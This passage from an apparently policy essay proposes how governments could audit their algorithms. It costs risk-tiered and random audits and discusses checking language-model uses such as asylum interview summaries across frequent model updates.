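In a document published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch data protection authority proposes a system to reduce such gaps. Elected representatives would set the limits for government algorithms, and agencies would actively disclose their tools to these representatives and to outside checkers. Audit offices, ombudsmen and journalists would then investigate and report back. A government letter to the Tweede Kamer adds that an organisation's leaders should answer to their elected council for an audit statement on their algorithms, and that central regulators can build on this. Such statements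 could cover hundreds of municipalities that no national auditor has time to visit, but they would be of little use if councillors couldn't tell a thorough audit from a completed checklist.

A dedicated body doesn't close the gap by itself, since 15 auditors can't examine 433 tools quickly either. It matters more that somebody has a legal duty to keep a complete list, decide which tools need an audit and make sure a named institution carries it out. A small central unit could do this and lend its specialists to the auditor or ombudsman who already has the right to see the files. At Spain's planned cost per post, a unit of twenty would cost about €2.4 million a year. Such a unit seems a better first step than a large new regulator where existing institutions are independent and have strong access to records. Where those institutions are weak or captured, lending them statisticians would achieve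 little, and the case for a new body is stronger.

### Full audits for high-stakes tools

The list would also let auditors examine some tools more thoroughly than others. The AI Act already works this way. It bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for about 30 high-risk uses in eight areas, and requires little more than transparency for chatbots.

Suppose a government has 433 tools, and 40 of them can stop someone's income, affect a person's liberty or do something equally serious. At €122,000 per audit, fully auditing all 433 every four years would cost about €13.2 million a year. Auditing only the 40 on the same schedule would cost €1.2 million a year, and a yearly two-day check of each of the others would add about €0.4 million.

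Agencies would have a reason to describe their tools as harmless. To discourage this, the body could also fully audit ten randomly chosen tools from the lower group each year, for another €1.2 million. If agencies had wrongly placed 20 tools in that group, the sample would include at least one of them in about 41% of years. Together with a penalty for misleading descriptions, these audits would give agencies some reason to be honest.

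Tools should be sorted by what they can do to people, not by how advanced they are. Robodebt's simple averaging would have belonged in the top group, and so would a program that only summarises asylum interviews.

### One language model, many uses

General-purpose language models make it harder to decide what counts as one tool. The same model might summarise asylum interviews, answer questions about tax and draft letters to tenants. An auditor who finds that it answers tax questions well learns little about whether it leaves arrests out of interview summaries. Each audit should therefore cover a particular use, including the agency's instructions to the model, the documents it receives and how officials check its work.

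Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the systems built on them. This makes sense because 27 countries don't each need to test the same model for the same general weaknesses. In the Tweede Kamer questions, some Dutch MPs worried that the Commission would be vulnerable to lobbying and to pressure from the American government. National authorities would also need to hear quickly about any fault the Commission found, since one fault could affect hundreds of uses.

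Frequent updates add to the cost. An audit of a points checklist stays valid until somebody changes the points or the population changes, but a supplier may replace a language model several times a year. In the Home Office's pilot, specialists rejected 9% of summaries. They would need to check about 1,700 summaries from each version to have a good chance of noticing that a new one had raised the rejection rate to 12%. At half an hour per summary and four new versions a year, checking one use of one model would take about two people working full-time.

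Agencies can cut this cost with a contract clause that lets them keep an old version until they have tested the new one. They could also have other software screen the summaries first, as long as people regularly check what it misses. An overseer could keep a secret set of interviews with known facts and test every new version on them, so that neither the agency nor the supplier could tune the system to pass. For low-stakes uses, such as drafting a notice about library hours, it would be reasonable to skip all of this and wait for complaints.
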